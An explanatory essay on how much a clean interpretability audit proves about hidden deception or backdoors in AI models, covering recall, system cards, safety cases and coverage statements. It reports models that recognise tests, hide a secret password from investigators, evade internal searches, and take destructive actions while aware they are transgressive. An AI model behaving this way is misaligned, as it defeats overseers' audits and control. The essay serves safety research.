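Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a less demanding case in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, arguing that interpretability is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards for powerful AI. The reasoning is that a deceptive model could learn to give the answers its developers want, but faking the computation behind those answers would be harder. A test of the model's internals could therefore reveal something that ordinary questioning missed.

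*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, cites work in which researchers used activations to detect deceptive behaviour that standard behavioural tests had missed. It also warns that capable models could learn to resist these methods, for example by spreading a computation over many components. Recall measured on current models could then overestimate recall on later ones.

Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, doubts that any current approach will be reliable enough on its own. In a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, he said that people should not expect that much confidence from any field of safety research. He once hoped for the most ambitious version of interpretability but now thinks it is probably dead. He recommends combining several imperfect safeguards and thinks that even a "mediumly" reliable way to find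 deceptive AI would be very valuable.

In the calculations above, finding nothing in an audit with 50% recall roughly halves the probability of a hidden behaviour, which is a large benefit from one test. Reducing that probability much further requires either very high recall or several methods that miss different things.

Wiblin suggests that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would be useful alongside other safeguards. If misses were random, this would give an 81% chance of noticing a particular concept at a particular moment, and a plan that used the concept several times would be harder to miss. But if the concept is always among the 10% that the method cannot detect, looking more often will not help.

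### Proving a negative

No percentage of understanding is obviously enough to rule out deception. If researchers understand 99.9% of a model, a mechanism for deception that uses 0.01% of its components could be entirely in the part they don't understand.

In principle, auditors could avoid having to find every dangerous component by running only the part of the model they understand. If the reduced model still worked well, they could deploy it and discard the rest, including anything dangerous in it. But it is hard to decide what counts as understanding. The exact activation strengths of an SAE's latents can carry information that their labels omit, so a reduced model made only of labelled parts could still contain a mechanism that nobody has noticed.

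An explanation can also seem complete when it isn't. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of networks trained on group operations, such as combining the rotations of a shape. In 2023, researchers proposed an explanation of the algorithm these networks learned. In 2024, another team argued that it was incomplete and offered an alternative, and in 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete. These were small networks trained on precisely defined tasks, so explanations of language models are probably no easier to complete.

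*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that, for a restricted class of networks, no method can reliably detect some deliberately hidden behaviours, even with full access to the weights. More generally, if one of the ten percentage points in the original 10% belongs to behaviours that none of an auditor's methods can find, the probability will never fall below about 1.1%, however many clean results follow.

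### What a partial search supports

*Understanding AI from the Inside* calls false confidence from partial coverage perhaps the most insidious risk of interpretability. In one of its hypothetical examples, researchers examine 30% of a model's computations and report that they found no deception circuit. If such a circuit is equally likely to be anywhere in those computations and the researchers would recognise it on sight, this result lowers a 10% probability that the model has one only to 7.2%.

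In another example, a safety team fine-tunes a model and then analyses the 1,000 SAE features most relevant to malicious properties. The team finds none that contribute to deceptive behaviour and concludes that the model is safer. But features with harmless-sounding descriptions can also contribute to deception, and the team never tested them.

In a dictionary with 12 million alive latents, 1,000 features are less than 0.01% of the total. Recall could be much higher than that because the team chose the most suspicious features, but it could also be close to zero if the model's deception relies on features that don't look suspicious. Testing the same ranking on models with known deceptive behaviour would help distinguish these cases.

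The review advises researchers to state what fraction of the behaviours, features or computations they examined, along with their tools and those tools' limitations. For example, they could say that they found no deception circuit among the nodes and connections with the top 10% of attribution scores, rather than claim that none exists. If they searched a simplified replacement for the model, such as a network of transcoders, they should limit the conclusion to the replacement, because the original may produce the same output in a different way.

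Reporting the fraction of components examined is useful because readers can see what the researchers left out. But that fraction doesn't measure recall, the share of important components that the search included. The components with the top 10% of attribution scores might include nearly all those that matter, or they might omit an important attention head because its gradient is close to zero. The fraction also depends on which units are counted, since the same search could cover every neuron in one layer, 2% of the neurons in the model and none of its attention heads.

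### What recent system cards report

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the results of pre-release tests, includes large-scale monitoring of the model's activations on reinforcement learning transcripts. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, part of an unofficial summary of the card, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. *Section 4b* of the same summary adds that an automated pipeline identified latents for concepts such as deception and reward hacking, and checked periodic samples of transcripts.

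The search covered one layer, a set of chosen concepts and a sample of transcripts. This scope does not determine its recall, because a concept could be clearer in another layer or appear only in transcripts outside the sample.

The card also describes a test of how well the model could hide a secret password. The model still kept the secret about 15% of the time after 100 turns with an investigator (*Section 4b*). This is a measured miss rate for questioning, and a similar figure for searches of the model's internals would be useful.

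Other internal investigations start from behaviour researchers have already seen. In tests of Claude Mythos 5 in 2026, Anthropic found that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Interpretability analyses indicated that it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. Researchers can examine an example like this directly without a coverage guarantee, but they need one to conclude that something is absent.

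*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from the automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, and a judge then scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of at least 6 for evaluation awareness means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that the evidence links this to a concrete choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored at least 6, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1.

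Reviewing every transcript is better than reviewing a sample, but the 43% figure includes only transcripts in which the reviewers found strong evidence, not cases they missed. cheema also objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, evaluation awareness changes the model's behaviour.

A clean audit is weaker evidence if the model recognises some of the tests. Suppose an audit has 1,000 clean conversations, but in 430 of them the model recognised the test and would have behaved well for that reason alone. The zero-event bound on the rate of bad behaviour then rises from 3/1,000 to 3/570, or from 0.3% to about 0.5%, as long as the other 570 are still representative. If the model recognises exactly the tests that would reveal the behaviour, adding more of them won't help.

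Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) draws on more than audits to argue that unknown severe misalignment across most contexts is very unlikely. The argument is based partly on experience with earlier models and on how the company trained the current ones. In the formula above, these are reasons to choose a low starting probability p, and the company's alignment assessment then provides further evidence.

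The report argues that unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts has low expected harm. It lists as a limitation that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low. The company attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. When auditors learn of a behaviour that an audit should have found, they should also lower their estimate of the audit's recall, which makes its other clean results less reassuring.

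### Completeness in a safety case

Even a search with perfect recall covers only the dangers that someone has decided to search for. Safety engineers therefore ask for a completeness argument, a reason to believe that a list of hazards has no serious gaps. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) looked for a completeness argument in the safety case that Google DeepMind published in 2025 about Gemini 2.5 Pro.

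DeepMind argued that a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both. It considered three threats, in which a model sabotages code, research or decisions. Barrett and colleagues found no argument that this list was complete. They ask developers for a hazard log of each hazard's causes, consequences and severity, with an argument that the log is complete. They also recommend that external reviewers independently work out the possible routes to harm and compare them with the developer's list.

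DeepMind's own analysis suggests why showing that an AI system lacks stealth is not enough to rule out severe harm. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems, which required no stealth. If an AI system could cause a similar failure, even perfect evidence that it lacks stealth would not rule out that harm. Much of DeepMind's text limits the argument to deliberate scheming, but its top-level claim covers severe harm in general.

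Comparing two lists of hazards has the same weakness as comparing two SAEs. If the reviewers find a new hazard, the developer's list was incomplete, but finding none doesn't show that the list was complete, because both groups may have overlooked the same hazard.

The review also examines how strongly DeepMind's evidence supports its claims. For each test result, the reviewers asked whether it would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false, the same comparison as in the formula above. They judged that the stealth tests support the claim that the model lacks top human-level stealth on those tasks moderately, but the broader claim about deployment only weakly. They gave no numbers because the probabilities would be subjective and the tests overlap. Several stealth tests measure similar skills, so together they provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests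 would.

Behavioural tests also can't easily distinguish a model that lacks an ability from one that has it and doesn't use it. Barrett and colleagues note that DeepMind did not use interpretability to investigate this. An internal search could provide a different kind of evidence, but finding nothing would be useful only if the developer could also show how often such a search finds abilities that are present.

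In many safety-critical industries, engineers have to show that the probability of failure is around one in a billion. By the zero-event bound, this would take about three billion tests without a failure, so the reviewers argue that behavioural tests alone cannot provide enough assurance for a system that could cause severe harm. They want developers to combine behavioural tests with other evidence, including evidence about how the organisation builds and supervises the system.

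### A usable coverage statement

A coverage statement should give readers enough information to calculate how much evidence a clean result provides. If the search were for components that make a model write insecure code, the statement might contain the following (the numbers are invented).

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Units | Every MLP neuron in the model, but no attention heads and no combinations of neurons |
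| Inputs | 100,000 coding conversations, drawn at random from one month of use |
| Effect threshold | An average change of at least 0.04 in the log probability of insecure code |
| Measured recall | 24 of 40 planted backdoors, or 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 43% to 75% |
| Assumptions | Effects roughly add up, future conversations resemble the sample, and real backdoors resemble the planted ones |

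Assuming no false alarms, a clean result from this search would lower a starting probability of 10% to 4.3%, or to between about 2.7% and 5.9% across the confidence interval for recall. A reader worried about a backdoor unlike any of the 40 planted ones should reject the last assumption, and may have good reason to stay close to 10%. The statement should also make clear that the effect threshold applies to an average, which can hide a large but rare effect.

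The recall figure should come from cases similar to the ones that matter, which may be hard to find. Anthropic tried to measure how often four latents activated when their concepts were present. For each concept, it used Claude to search 160,000 text snippets for relevant passages. This produced too few examples for the Golden Gate Bridge, a relatively rare concept. When that happens, the statement should list recall as unmeasured instead of using a figure from more common concepts.

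The audit report should also specify which version of the model was searched and what would make the result out of date. Barrett and colleagues recommend setting such conditions in advance, including model updates, sudden gains in capability and changes in where the model is deployed. Even a small update could add a backdoor after the search, and a clean result for the previous version would provide no evidence about that backdoor.
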